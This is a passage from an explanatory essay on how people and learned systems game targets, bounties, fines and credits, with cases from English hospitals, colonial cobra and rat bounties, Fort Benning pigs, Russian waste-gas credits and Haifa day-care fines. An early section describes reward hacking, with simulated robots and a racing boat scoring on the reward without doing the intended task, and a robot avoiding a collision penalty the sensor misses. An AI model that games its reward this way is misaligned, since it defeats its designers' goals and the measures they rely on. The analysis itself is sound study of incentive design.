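# How penalties and incentive schemes are gamed by people and by learned systems

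## What does it mean to game a penalty or an incentive?

Governments, firms and designers of machine-learning systems often try to change behaviour by attaching a reward or a penalty to something they can count. Gaming means improving the count without delivering the result it was meant to track. Economists, students of public administration and computer scientists have all written about gaming, in cases ranging from bounties on vermin to the training of simulated robots.

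In the 2000s, the government set targets for how long patients could wait in English emergency departments, and some hospitals gamed them. Bevan and Hood (2006) examined the targets in *What's measured is what matters*, and Thomas and Uminsky (2020) retell some of their findings in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room. Some put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that staff saw 90% of patients in under four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed reported a wait that short.

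Economists call whoever sets the incentive (an employer, a regulator, the designer of a training process) the principal, and whoever responds to it (a person, an organisation or a learned system) the agent. The goal is what the principal wants. The measure is the recorded quantity that the reward or penalty depends on, and it stands in for the goal. Here the principal was the government, the agents were the hospitals, the goal was prompt and decent care, and the measure was the share of patients seen within four hours. Bevan and Hood call this substitution of the measure for the goal synecdoche, taking a part for the whole, and add that government by targets assumes that gaming does not matter.

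Gaming means improving one's payoff under the measure in a way that fails to serve the goal or defeats it. The University of Oxford's *Professor Christopher Hoods research on results targets cited*, a news item, defines it more narrowly as efforts by staff and managers to hit a target even if the overall quality of the service falls. The wider definition also covers effort that neither helps nor harms the goal. It does not refer to motive, which matters when the agent is a computer program.

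### Learned systems and penalised rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. The program receives a description of its situation, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number computed by the designer's code. The program's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, usually a large set of adjustable numbers that turn a situation into probabilities over actions. Training runs the policy many times and adjusts those numbers so that actions that led to more total reward become more probable. The designer's wishes are expressed only in the reward and the situations used in training. If two policies earn the same reward, the reward does not favour the one the designer would have liked.

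To discourage something, the designer can subtract a penalty term, so that training aims at

r − λc

where r is the reward for the task, c is the recorded amount of the unwanted quantity, and λ (lambda), the penalty weight, sets how much reward one unit of c costs. Suppose that a warehouse robot earns reward for deliveries and that a sensor on its front bumper counts collisions. A shortcut that brings in 3 more units of reward at the cost of one more collision pays whenever λ is below 3. In general a change of behaviour pays when the extra r exceeds λ times the extra c.

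If λ is too small, the robot keeps colliding because it gains more than the penalty takes away. A larger λ fixes that, but c includes only the collisions that the bumper registers. A robot that reverses into the shelves has a c of zero, so it receives no penalty whatever the value of λ. Raising λ even strengthens the incentive to reverse, because each collision that the sensor misses now avoids a larger penalty. We can't tell from the formula whether training actually finds such behaviour, so that has to be tested.

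When a learned system scores highly on the training reward without doing the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026), a trade article, retells two familiar examples. In one, a robot trained to move fast became very tall and fell over, which covered ground more quickly than walking. In the other, a simulated racing boat circled to collect bonuses and never finished the course. Thomas and Uminsky mention a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo in which the computer player learned to pass forever if the rules let it pass. These examples involve rewards rather than penalties, but the structure is the same, because each system scored well on a measure that poorly captured what its designers wanted.

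### Four routes

An incentive can go wrong in four ways. Paying people to remove something can lead them to make more of it, as in the doubtful story that people in colonial India bred cobras for the bounty. An agent can treat a penalty as a price and pay it. For example, parents might regard a day-care centre's fine for late collection as the fee for an extra half-hour. An agent can also displace the unwanted behaviour to a place, time or form that the measure does not record. *Notes on Targeting* (2023) describes hospitals holding patients in ambulances, where the target does not yet apply, so the patients wait just as long but nobody counts the wait. Finally, an agent can alter the record, as teachers and principals in Georgia, Texas and several other American states did when they changed students' test scores.

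Each kind of gaming leaves the principal with a different problem. An agent who pays the penalty and carries on leaves an accurate record, so the principal can see the problem and raise the penalty. Displacement also leaves an accurate record, but of the wrong place. When people breed the pest, every carcass they hand in is real, so the principal has to check the living population to discover the problem. An altered record is false, but an auditor with access to the originals may catch it.

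### When the record rises and when it lies

An incentive backfires when it increases what the principal meant it to reduce. People use the word loosely for two results that call for different evidence. In the first, the recorded quantity goes up, as when a day-care centre starts fining late parents and its register shows more lateness. In the second, the record improves while the real quantity stays the same or worsens, and only the worsening is a backfire. A bounty on snakes that led people to breed them would backfire in this second way, since the count of dead snakes would rise while the number of live ones also grew.

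Records are enough to show that the recorded quantity rose, provided that nobody has changed how they keep them. The quantity needs to be measured under the same definition before and after the penalty began, and ideally compared with a similar group that faced no penalty, in case something else raised the numbers. Officials may also have started recording offences more carefully once they had a financial reason to, and this explanation needs to be ruled out.

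To show that the record improved while reality did not, one needs a second source that the incentive does not affect, such as a survey, an audit or a direct count, with data from both before and after the scheme began. In the hospital case, a single comparison found a gap of 21 percentage points between official numbers and patients' answers. This is good reason to think that the official numbers made the hospitals look better than they were, though patients may misremember or start the clock earlier than the hospital does. The gap does not show that waits grew longer; they may have fallen, but by less than the official numbers implied.

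Patterns in a record can hint at gaming. Thomas and Uminsky report that Bevan and Hood list threshold effects, in which results cluster at the target, among the habits of Soviet factories. But results also cluster there when people work honestly and stop once they reach the target.

### Fraud, incompetence and bad prices

Gaming, unlike fraud, does not require deception, though the same act can be both. Thomas and Uminsky recount that managers at the American bank Wells Fargo put intense pressure on staff to sell each customer more products, and staff opened 3.5 million fraudulent deposit and credit card accounts without the customers' consent. A hospital that keeps an ambulance waiting outside, by contrast, may not have lied to anyone, so an inspector who looks only for lies will miss the gaming.

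An incompetent agent is usually easy to tell from one that is gaming the measure, because it tends to do badly on both the measure and the goal. The principal's own errors are harder to tell from gaming. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal under pressure, and only the adversarial kind involves an agent with different aims. In the regressional kind, a principal who picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors, so the winners on average do worse than their scores suggested. In the extremal kind, a relation that holds over the ordinary range fails outside it, as a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit. In the causal kind, the principal's own action breaks the link, as when enough windmills are built in one area to change the wind that the siting model had predicted.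 A measure that has stopped tracking its goal is therefore only weak evidence that anyone gamed it.

Gaming is hardest to distinguish from an honest trade-off made under a badly weighted target. *Notes on Targeting* gives the example of a target for the number of surgical operations, under which hospitals tend to do many simple operations in place of a single long and complex one. Such a hospital reports truthfully and follows the principal's rule that every operation counts equally. By the definition above, this is gaming if the simple operations did little for anyone, but if patients needed them too, it looks more like a sensible response to a badly designed target.

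It is similarly unclear whether paying a fine counts as gaming. A driver who pays a road toll is doing what the scheme invites. If the principal wanted to stop the behaviour altogether, it needed a constraint, a stated limit that a solution must meet, rather than a penalty that the agent may choose to accept. I would sooner call the result the principal's mistake than gaming by the agent.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

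People often cite two maxims in place of a theory of gaming. In the early 1970s central banks increasingly guided policy by the money supply. Each tended to target the measure of the money stock that had kept the steadiest relation to nominal national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down, and the measures chosen as targets seemed to be the worst affected. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The paper reappeared as a chapter, Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

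In a first-person encyclopedia entry, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He adds that authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, and may hold back when they notice the other side manipulating the outcome, a point that later users of the law tend to omit. The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997 and is much more sweeping than the original.

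The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar view from evaluating public programmes, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he arguably got there first. Campbell (1979), in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, held that the more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely its use is to also "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, but it included a comparison from Chicago, where people distrusted the voting figures, which elaborate precautions protected, and trusted the census, which had few. He attributed this to the jobs, money and power that depended on the votes, whereas until recently very little had depended on the census.

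A principal can't use either maxim to predict when the failure will occur or how large it will be. Goodhart's phrase "will tend to" allows for exceptions but doesn't specify them. Campbell's law says that corruption increases as an indicator is used more, but not by how much.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between the two, which they at first assume is unrelated to G. When only the options with the highest M are kept, the effect on the goal depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. If ξ follows a normal distribution, very large discrepancies are so rare that a high G still contributes much to a high M, and the correlation between M and G among the selected options weakens extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter.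 If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, options with very large discrepancies fill the top of the ranking and the correlation becomes negative. They call Goodhart's law weak when further pressure on the measure doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal.

The limit on how narrowly to select depends heavily on whether the discrepancies are thick-tailed or normal. When a measure's correlation with the goal is 0.99 across all the options, their rule of thumb for thick-tailed discrepancies is to select no more narrowly than the top 14%, while their approximate formula for normal discrepancies gives a limit of about the top one in fifty billion. At a correlation of 0.9, the thick-tailed limit is just under half. A principal who knows only the correlation cannot tell which case applies.

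In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) let the discrepancy between the measure and the goal depend on the goal. When both the goal and the discrepancy are normally distributed and the goal varies more, the correlation between measure and goal among top scorers still falls to zero, but the goal keeps rising as selection tightens. They call this case benign, and it shows that a correlation of zero does not prove harm. In their other example, large discrepancies occur with low values of the goal, and tighter selection drives the goal down to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the discrepancy has a thinner tail, so tail thickness alone does not determine how selection affects the goal.

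These models describe selection among existing options, whereas people and firms can create the discrepancy themselves. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) include the cost of doing so. They consider a statistical model that is fitted to clean data and then used on agents who can manipulate their inputs to get a better prediction. If the cost grows with the square of the manipulation, an agent pushes each input in proportion to the weight the model gives it, and the model multiplies the push by the same weight. The bias is therefore proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so doubling every weight quadruples the bias. This is a reason to use ridge regression, a standard fitting method that penalises squared weights. If the cost depends on the percentage change in an input rather than the absolute change, they find the standard penalties inappropriate.

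## When does paying for removal produce more of the thing removed?

A bounty pays for proof that someone has removed a pest. People can get that proof by hunting wild animals or by rearing their own, and they choose whichever costs less. Hunting gets more expensive as the easy catches run out, while the cost of rearing each animal stays roughly the same.

If the bounty is less than the cost of rearing an animal, nobody rears them, and people hunt until the next catch would cost them more than the bounty. Rearing becomes profitable once the bounty exceeds that cost. Anyone with limited time and money will then hunt only until catching another animal costs as much as rearing one, because beyond that point the same effort yields more animals through rearing. Raising the bounty further therefore brings in more reared animals but no more wild ones.

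Suppose that villagers in an Indian district spend n/100 annas' worth of labour catching the nth cobra of the month (an anna was a sixteenth of a rupee), so the 100th costs 1 anna and the 800th costs 8. Rearing a cobra costs 4 annas, and the villagers can spare 3,200 annas' worth of labour a month. At a bounty of 3 annas, they catch 300 wild cobras and rear none. At 8 annas, they would use all their labour to catch 800 if rearing were impossible. Since they can rear cobras, they stop hunting at 400, when catching another would cost more than rearing one. They have then used 800 annas' worth of labour, and they spend the other 2,400 rearing 600 cobras. Officials count 1,000 dead cobras instead of 800, but only 400 came from the wild. The bounties total 8,000 annas, whereas a bounty just under 4 annas would have removed almost as many wild cobras for about 1,600.

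The result depends on labour being scarce. If the villagers could hire any number of workers at the same wage, they would hunt until catching a cobra cost 8 annas, and they would also rear cobras until the money ran out.

At this point the officials have wasted money, but the bounty hasn't backfired, because the district still has fewer wild cobras than it would have had without it. The number of wild cobras rises only if reared ones get out, which is why the ending of the cobra story matters.

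### The cobra story

In the usual version of the cobra story, British officials in India offered a bounty on cobras and people bred them for the money. When the officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their worthless snakes. The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in 2001. The fullest search for evidence behind the story is *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue and conservation group. The society searched newspapers and official proceedings and found no record from the time of a breeding operation or a prosecution. It has an interest in this result, since it argues against killing snakes as a means of control and wants people to drop the term "cobra effect", which it regards as a racist fable.

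In 1872 the Madras Presidency, one of the main provinces of British India, began to offer 2 annas for every venomous snake. People brought in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. The government paid £15,728 for the year's total of more than 1.25 million snakes, about a third of which arrived in March 1873. On 28 May 1873 it restricted the reward to cobras and halved it to 1 anna. In September the *Morning Advertiser*, a London newspaper, reported an allegation that some people had bred cobras to collect the reward. The writer doubted it, because the province had so much uncultivated scrub that the supply of wild snakes to catch seemed unlimited.

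Returns could swing widely for ordinary reasons, even though the jump from 74 to 425,057 looks suspicious. In Bengal in 1874 officials offered 2 annas, about a day's wage, for dangerous work with no guarantee of a catch. They ran the trial outside the snake season and, in one district, made people bring the cobras in alive over a journey of several hours. Most divisions reported no cobras. The Bengal count for 1875 was 82,391, and the *Driffield Times*, an English newspaper, insinuated that people had reared nine-tenths of them in their back yards. The Friends of Snakes Society points out that this would mean more than 74,000 back-yard cobras, and that a scheme that ran through the rains would collect far more snakes anyway.

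Dr Edward Nicholson came closest to an experiment when he tried out rewards at Bangalore in 1873. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) recounts the trial from the India Office records. At 8 annas a cobra, one group of villages sent in as many as 20 snakes at a time. When he cut the rate to 3 annas, the number fell considerably. He concluded that a low reward would not noticeably reduce the cobra population. A high one, he thought, would lead people to seek cobras in distant places and keep them "alive until required for the market", so spending would have no limit and Bangalore would have nearly as many cobras as before.

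Nicholson predicted that people would import and store snakes rather than breed them, but the arithmetic is much the same. If hunters can always go one district further, the cost of fetching a cobra from elsewhere stays fairly flat and takes the place of k. Once catching another cobra locally costs more than that, raising the reward in Bangalore removes more cobras from other districts but no more from Bangalore itself.

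By 1877 officials were treating breeding as an obvious consequence of generous rewards. In a resolution of 23 April, the Bombay government argued that a higher scale would simply "put a premium on breeding them", but it cited no case. Ten years later the same government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people were breeding snakes for the reward. H. M. Phipson, its honorary secretary, called this "highly improbable" and wrote that, as far as he knew, the cobra had never bred in confinement. He thought the rumour probably came from forest people who collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young proved venomous. He wanted officials to encourage the practice, which does remove snakes from the wild, though at an age when many would have died anyway.

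Sir Joseph Fayrer, the India Office's senior medical authority, wrote in a note of 24 November 1891 that breeding venomous snakes "would never pay" because they take so long to reach full development. In the terms used here, he was claiming that k exceeded any b on offer. The society finds his testimony especially useful because he favoured rewards, but that should count against it. Breeding was the standing objection to the policy he was promoting, so he had every reason to dismiss it. His argument also assumes that breeders had to wait for full-grown snakes, whereas Phipson described people claiming rewards on hatchlings. Phipson's point that nobody was known to have bred cobras in captivity is better evidence.

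Some people at the time suspected or predicted that snakes would be bred for the reward and others doubted it, but nobody is known to have documented any breeding. The evidence for a release is weaker still. None of the contemporary passages that the society quotes mentions one, and Madras, where the rumour started, cut its reward rather than ending it. Fayrer's 1878 paper still lists the province as paying 1 anna a snake. A mass release big enough to undo a campaign that had killed over a million snakes should appear in the archives, even if a few small breeders might not.

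### Rats' tails in Hanoi

The evidence for farming is much better in Hanoi. In 1902 French officials there feared that rats arriving from southern China by ship and train would bring bubonic plague, and the city's new sewers had given the rats a good place to breed. The officials offered a small sum for each rat. The historian Michael Vann explains in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018) that they asked people to bring only the tails because they did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall.

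After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails on the outskirts of the city. They also discovered rat farms in suburban villages and a black market that drew on all of Tonkin, in northern Vietnam. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Vann tells Franceschini that people cut off the tails and let the rats go so that they would produce more rats.

Because officials accepted tails as proof, hunters could collect the bounty without killing the rat. Cutting off the tail and letting the rat go earned the same payment as killing it, and left an animal that could breed and so supply more tails. Hunters released rats routinely while the scheme was running, rather than after officials cancelled it, so the bounty could have increased the number of rats even if nobody had farmed them.

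It is unknown whether the bounty left Hanoi with more rats than it would otherwise have had. Vann's work began with a file in the French colonial archives that held about a hundred printed forms, with daily numbers of rats killed in two districts of the city between April and July 1902. The counts start at a few hundred, often reach 7,000 to 14,000, exceed 20,000 on one day and then dwindle to zero on the last page. The file contained no explanation for them, so Vann pieced together the rest, including the farms and the smuggling, from memoirs, medical records and other archival sources in France and Vietnam. His research is good evidence that officials found people farming rats for the bounty. However, in the two interviews he does not say how many tails came from farmed or smuggled rats, and he mentions no count of live rats.

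### Pigs at Fort Benning

Researchers did count the living animals at Fort Benning, a 737-square-kilometre army base on the Georgia-Alabama border. In June 2007 the base began paying hunters $25 for each wild pig's tail, with the stated goal of eradicating the pigs. It raised the rate to $40 in January 2008 after hunters complained about fuel prices. Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams (2017), in *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities*, report that hunters killed 1,138 pigs by the following February. The programme cost $57,296, about $50 a pig, with $35,950 spent on bounties and the rest on traps and bait.

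The researchers were already running camera surveys in two study areas for another project. They put out corn, took a picture every three minutes, and used the repeated counts at each site to estimate density. In the southern area the estimate rose about 130%, from 1.52 pigs per square kilometre to 3.52, and the two margins of error are far from overlapping. In the northern area it rose 23%, from 1.58 to roughly 1.9, which is within the first estimate's margin of error. Family groups also grew, and the ratio of juveniles to adult females roughly tripled.

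Nobody appears to have farmed pigs. The base handed out bagged corn and canteen scraps as bait, and Ditchkoff and colleagues suggest that this extra food helped sows raise more young. They also suspect that hunters chose pigs for the best return on effort or the best trophies, rather than targeting those that mattered most for population growth. The bait hypothesis fits the difference between the two areas, since the rules banned baiting, trapping and night hunting in the north. But hunters in the south took most of their pigs by ordinary daytime hunting, and habitat could also explain the difference, because the north was mostly upland pine and the south mostly bottomland hardwood.

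The study can't show how many pigs there would have been without the bounty, because it had no comparison area outside the scheme and the cameras started at the end of July, after the bounty had begun. The cameras ran only until February, so a seasonal rise in young pigs would look the same as an effect of the bounty. The study acknowledges that the surveys were not designed for this purpose. The size of the herd is also uncertain. Fox News reported an estimate of 6,000 pigs on the base, but the first survey's densities, applied to the whole base, would give only about 1,100.

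We can be more confident that the scheme removed few extra pigs. Before the bounty, hunters on the base killed an average of 939 pigs a year without pay, and the population stayed roughly stable. If they would have killed that many without the bounty, the army paid nearly $290 for each of about 200 additional pigs. This comparison is rough because the bounty figure covers about nine months rather than a year.

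The pig case also shows that a bounty below k, though it prevents farming, doesn't guarantee that the hunt reduces the population. Ditchkoff and colleagues cite earlier programmes that failed because they paid too little to make anyone hunt harder, and others that failed because they paid enough to make fraud or farming worth the risk. For fast breeders such as rabbits and mice, there may be no useful rate in between, because the animals reproduce faster than people can remove them.

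### Credits for destroying waste gas

The best-measured case involves chemical plants, which record their output and waste. Plants that make HCFC-22, a coolant for refrigerators and air conditioners and a raw material for non-stick plastics, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23, typically 1.5 to 4 tonnes for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Operators can reduce the amount by tuning the process, which also increases the yield of HCFC-22, or they can burn the gas. Without a rule or payment that gives them a reason to do either, they usually vent it. A second gas, sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), is itself a product, used mainly in electrical equipment, and some of it escapes in the off-gas when a plant makes it.

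Tonne for tonne, HFC-23 and SF6 warm the climate far more than carbon dioxide does. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of SF6 as 23,900. The treaty let companies earn one tradable credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that they cut from emissions. At €10 a credit, a plant earned €117,000 for destroying a tonne of HFC-23 and €239,000 for destroying a tonne of SF6.

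Burning the gas cost far less than the credits were worth. According to *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015), the credits could even be worth more than it cost to make the HCFC-22. At a plant with a waste rate of 3%, each tonne of HCFC-22 comes with 30 kilograms of waste HFC-23. Burning it earns 351 credits, or €3,510 at €10 each. If that exceeds the cost of production, the plant can profit by making refrigerant just to burn the waste. It may also profit by running the process badly, because raising the waste rate from 3% to 4% earns another €1,170 per tonne of refrigerant and loses a little yield.

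The first evidence came from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the part of the treaty that credited projects in developing countries. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) used data from the registered HFC-23 projects and found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for destroying it than when they could. Total output of HCFC-22 also seemed to depend mainly on the CDM's rules. Comparing periods with and without credits gives stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because an industry-wide trend would not be expected to follow the crediting rules.

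The Russian plants came under a different scheme, Joint Implementation, which credited projects in countries that had their own emission targets. Three projects at two sites, KCKK Polymer in the Kirov region and HaloPolymer in Perm, covered four plants and earned 54 million credits. Two of the projects began under a CDM method with safeguards against making waste for profit, but in June 2011 they dropped the safeguards and backdated the change to January 2010. Credits were then selling for more than €10 each.

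Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss examined the monitoring data. Kollmuss and colleagues report that waste generation at both of these projects rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011, to levels unprecedented in the plants' history, and stayed high. Most of the increase, which included both HFC-23 and SF6, came from a higher waste rate rather than higher output, so strong demand for the products is an unlikely explanation. The third project, for SF6 at Perm, never had safeguards. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that the plant wasted 16.9 tonnes of SF6 for every 100 tonnes of useful product between 2008 and 2010, compared with 2 tonnes before it could earn credits.

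Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the four plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66–79% of the credits issued to them for the periods without safeguards. At €10 each, the excess credits would have been worth around €300 million. The price later fell below €1, so how much the companies actually earned depends on when they sold.

Even if the plants burned the extra gas before it could harm the climate, the credits caused harm because buyers used them in place of cuts at home, as Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*. If the Perm plant used to vent its waste and now burns all of it, then for every 100 tonnes of SF6 it sells, it has stopped releasing 2 tonnes but holds credits for 16.9. Buyers can therefore emit the equivalent of 14.9 tonnes of SF6, or about 356,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, without a matching cut.

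To guard against this, the treaty required each country to cancel one of its own emission allowances for every credit it issued. A country with a tight target would therefore have had to make up for false credits with real cuts. But Russia had a large surplus of allowances because its industry had collapsed after the end of the Soviet Union, so it could cancel them without cutting emissions.

It is unclear whether the plants made more waste gas or only reported more. The third project's developers drew it up in 2011 and 2012 and claimed credits back to 2008, so the waste rate of 16.9% comes from years before anyone had approved the project. Either the operators expected to earn credits eventually, or somebody reported more waste than the plant had made. Other details suggest that the records were unreliable. Kollmuss and colleagues found periods in which the first two projects reported burning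 more HFC-23 than they had generated, and the auditor did not flag this. The two SF6 projects together claimed to avoid 93 to 199 tonnes of emissions a year, while Russia's national inventory for 2000–2007 had put the country's total SF6 emissions at 28 to 53 tonnes a year. Inflated figures would produce the same excess credits and the same harm as real waste, but they would be a case of altering the record rather than making more of the gas the scheme paid to remove. The doubt about backdating does not apply to Schneider's CDM data.

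The two companies did not answer requests for comment from *Nature*, whose news story Scientific American republished. The body that supervised Joint Implementation did respond, and Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* reports that its vice-chair, Konrad Raeschke-Kessler, wanted countries to supervise the whole mechanism collectively. At the time, host governments approved almost all projects themselves, and 97% of credits had been issued without international oversight.

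### Where the condition holds, and what a cap does

For the gas credits, b is the value of the credits for one more tonne of waste, and k is the cost of making and burning that tonne, including any product the plant loses by doing so. The counterpart of hunting is burning the waste that the plant would have made anyway. That waste is limited to 1.5 to 4 tonnes per 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, and it is cheap to burn. Once the plant is burning all of it, a higher credit price cannot reduce emissions any further, and every additional credit has to come from extra waste. For HFC-23, b was €117,000 a tonne, well above k. None of the studies gives k in euros, so we can't tell how far the credit price would have had to fall before extra waste stopped being profitable.

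A principal that cannot set b below k can limit how much removal it pays for. In the cobra example, suppose officials keep the bounty at 8 annas but buy only 400 cobras a month. The 400 cobras that are cheapest to supply are all wild, so if the cheapest suppliers sell first, nobody rears any. If the limit is 1,000, the villagers fill the remaining 600 places with reared snakes, as they would with no limit. A limit therefore works only if it is no higher than the amount of genuine removal available.

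For a chemical plant, that amount is the waste it would have produced without the scheme. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year with 30 tonnes of waste, and the rules let it claim for waste of up to 3% of output. If it lets the rate rise to 4%, it earns nothing for the extra 10 tonnes and still has to pay to make and burn them. But it can earn more by producing another 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and claiming for another 30 tonnes of waste, so the rules need to limit the output eligible for claims as well as the waste rate.

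The Russian data give fairly strong evidence that such limits matter, since waste at two projects jumped when the safeguards were removed. But Schneider found that the CDM's rules largely determined HCFC-22 output, so if the limits are generous, plants may produce up to them.

It is hard to know what a plant would have done without the credits. Its own past is the obvious guide, but the plant usually reports that itself. The original documents for the first two Russian projects stated that the sites had already been burning some of their HFC-23 before the scheme began, which reduced the credits they could claim. In 2011 the projects declared this inaccurate and submitted revised documents stating that the sites had burned none. A different auditing firm confirmed each version. Schneider proposed using an ambitious benchmark for baseline emissions instead, which would make a plant's account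 of its history less important. If the benchmark is too strict, some operators may not bother to burn the gas, but credits were worth so much more than the cost of burning that there was plenty of room to tighten it.

The European Union went further and banned HFC-23 credits from its emissions trading system, which had been a very large market for credits. The ban removed the reward in that market for making extra waste, but also the reward for burning waste from normal production. Plants tend to vent that waste unless a regulation or a payment stops them.

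## Can a fine increase the behaviour it punishes?

The best-known evidence that a fine can increase the behaviour it punishes comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that more parents collected their children late after lateness began to cost money. This is surprising because nobody earns anything by paying a fine, so one would expect it to reduce lateness or, at worst, make no difference. Bounties and carbon credits, by contrast, can backfire because people earn money by producing more of what the principal wants removed.

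### The Haifa trial

The trial took place in ten private day-care centres between January and June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and if a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child. Parents rarely arrived after 4:30. The contract they had signed gave the closing time but no penalty for missing it.

Gneezy and Rustichini recorded late pick-ups for 20 weeks. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 new Israeli shekels (NIS 10, about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four centres served as a control group. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres cancelled the fine with another notice, which gave no reason.

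The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of NIS 1,400 or the NIS 75 fine for illegal parking. A babysitter earned NIS 15 to 20 an hour, so the fine for coming half an hour late was about the cost of half an hour of babysitting. The owner added the fines to the monthly bill and kept the money, while the teacher who stayed behind got nothing extra.

The weekly counts give these means for late pick-ups per centre per week:

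| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–8 (fine) | Weeks 9–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (fine cancelled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fined centres | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Over the twelve weeks of the fine, the fined centres averaged 16.4 late pick-ups a week, about twice as many as before, while the average at the control centres fell from 10.0 to 9.2. A typical centre had about 34 children and opened five days a week, so late pick-ups rose from roughly one in 20 to one in ten, and most parents still came on time on most days.

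The rise took several weeks. In the first week of the fine, mean lateness in the six centres fell to 6.5. It then climbed to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 over the next three weeks before levelling off. After the fine was cancelled, lateness stayed almost the same as in weeks 9–16. It averaged 16.4 over the whole fine period and 18.7 afterwards, but the lower figure includes the weeks when parents were still adjusting.

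### Why would parents respond this way?

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. To compare them, suppose that a parent comes late whenever the convenience is worth more than

f + e + m

where f is the fine, e is the expected cost of anything else the centre might do about lateness, and m is what the parent would give up to avoid imposing on the teacher. A fine raises f, as a larger penalty weight does in the training of a learned system, but it may also lower e or m.

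One explanation is that parents learned from the fine how lenient the centre was. Economists call a contract like the day-care agreement incomplete because it leaves some outcomes unspecified. Parents could reasonably fear that a centre would do something serious, such as excluding the child, if they were late too often. Suppose that avoiding this risk is worth NIS 15 to a parent and that consideration for the teacher is worth NIS 5. The parent then comes late only when the convenience is worth more than NIS 20. If the parent concludes from the fine that a NIS 10 charge is the worst that can happen, the fear disappears and the threshold falls to NIS 15, the charge plus consideration for the teacher. The parent is now late more often. When the centre cancels the fine, the parent still knows that the owner is lenient, so the threshold falls again, to NIS 5.

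Gneezy and Rustichini model late pickup at a day-care centre as a game with two kinds of owner. A severe owner can exclude a child, but a mild one can only charge a fine smaller than what lateness is worth to the parents. The parents don't know which kind they face, so they keep their lateness just low enough that neither kind would bother to act. If the owner introduces a fine, the parents conclude that she is mild and come as late as they like from then on. A mild owner who understood this would do nothing as long as the parents showed restraint. In the Haifa study, the researchers, rather than the owners, chose to introduce the fine.

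The other explanation is motivation crowding, in which a payment or penalty weakens someone's moral or social reasons for behaving well. Parents may have seen the teacher as doing them a kindness that they should not abuse. Once the extra time had a price, they felt free to buy as much as was convenient. Here the fine lowers m rather than e. If consideration for the teacher (m) was worth NIS 15 and fear of the owner (e) NIS 5, a NIS 10 fine that removes the consideration lowers the threshold from 20 to 15, as before.

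The explanations differ in what they predict when the fine ends. If unpaid help becomes a kindness again, m should recover and lateness should return to its original level. This did not happen within four weeks, although lateness had taken only about that long to double under the fine. To explain this, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They admit that using three norms to explain three facts may not look ideal.

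The information explanation needs no such addition, but it doesn't fit the results perfectly either. It predicts more lateness after the fine was removed than while it was in force, because being late was free again, but the settled rate hardly changed. Perhaps few parents had reasons that were strong enough to make them late when it was free but not when they would be fined.

Persistent lateness could have a third cause. A teacher already waiting with one child loses little if a second parent is late too. Once several parents come late, each has less reason to hurry, and the habit can outlast whatever started it. Persistent lateness is therefore evidence against the simplest form of crowding, but it does not show that parents had learned something about the owner.

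As evidence for crowding, Gneezy and Rustichini cite another of their experiments, which used rewards. They paid people NIS 60 to take part and asked them to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Some were also promised NIS 0.10, NIS 1 or NIS 3 per correct answer, and one group was told nothing about further payment. The group offered NIS 0.10 did worse than every other group, including the one offered nothing extra. There was no punishment to learn about, so fear of the experimenter cannot explain the result. The tiny reward might still have conveyed information, by suggesting that the experimenters did not much care about the answers.

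### How good is the evidence from Haifa?

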